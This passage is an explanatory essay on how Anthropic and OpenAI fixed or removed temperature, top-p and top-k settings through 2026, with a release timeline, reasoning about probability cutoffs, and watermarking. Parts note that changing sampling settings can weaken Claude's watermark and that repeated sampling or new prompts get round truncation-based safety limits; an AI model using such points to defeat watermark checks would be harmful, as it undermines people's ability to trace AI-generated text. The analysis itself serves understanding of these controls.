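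| May 2025 | The default top-p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 rejects requests that set both temperature and top-p |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 launches and rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| May and June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 do the same |
| August 2026 | Version 1.0 of the Python toolkit drops the three settings |
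| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 launches, and requests that use the settings can fail |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, Anthropic also applied the rule against setting temperature and top-p together to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's May 2025 change to its default top-p, from 0.999 to 0.99, shows that a default can fall far short of a safety limit. The new value excluded more unlikely tokens, but it raised the largest possible increase in the probability of a 1,000-token text from 2.7 to 23,000 times. Users could also undo the change by setting the old value. In the same update, Anthropic let users of extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, choose a top-p between 0.95 and 1. They could therefore turn the cutoff off but couldn't make it much stricter. A rule meant to keep outputs typical would have to do the reverse, letting users tighten the cutoff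 but not remove it.

The release notes for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 state the later restriction without giving a reason. Anthropic's *Migration guide* tells developers who are moving to Sonnet 5 to remove the sampling settings and guide the model's behaviour through prompting instead. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break code written for Opus 5, and none concerns sampling, so Opus 5.5 probably treats the settings as Opus 5 did. The release notes for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, don't mention the settings.

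Watermarking gives vendors a practical motive to keep decoding settings fixed. Anthropic marks Claude's text by changing the sampler's source of randomness. A secret key and the few preceding words determine which of the likely words comes next, so someone with the key can later check a text for the pattern. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark when a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k. The link between watermarking and the removal of these settings is an inference, not Anthropic's stated explanation.

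OpenAI restricted these settings on its reasoning models earlier. In August 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the models on its Azure cloud service listed temperature and top-p among the unsupported settings. A developer who tried a temperature of 0.2 on GPT-5 mini got an error because only the default of 1 was allowed, according to a post titled *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's user forum. The restriction seems tied to reasoning, because OpenAI accepts temperature and top-p for GPT-5.4 only when the user turns reasoning off.

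Microsoft's list of unsupported settings also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. Without them, outsiders can't calculate how many tokens a cutoff excludes or how much it raises the probabilities of the rest. If a vendor relied on truncation for safety, its customers would have to trust the vendor about the effect.

Both companies now offer an effort setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Effort interacts with the limit on probability, even though it isn't a sampling setting, because more reasoning means more tokens. If the vendor applies top-p with p below 1, each extra token can add another factor of up to 1/p.

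Fixing the settings doesn't prevent a large search. A user can send the same request a thousand times at the default temperature and keep the best reply. In tests by Orly and colleagues, the best temperature for 1,024 attempts at code or mathematics was between 0.7 and 1.3, so a fixed temperature of 1 weakens such a search only a little. A fixed temperature does stop a user from raising it far enough to make very rare tokens common, which removes one of the two ways to widen the pool through the sampler.

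Some users may not know that the settings are fixed. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 and returns a normal reply, whereas Anthropic's service returns an error. A researcher who compared Opus 4.7 at several temperatures through OpenRouter would see only random variation and might conclude that temperature makes no difference to safety.

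The limits worked out above don't apply to prompting, the replacement that Anthropic recommends, because they all compare a text's probabilities under the same prompt. A new prompt can raise a text's probability from one in a billion to one in two, and a fixed top-p then lets the text through.
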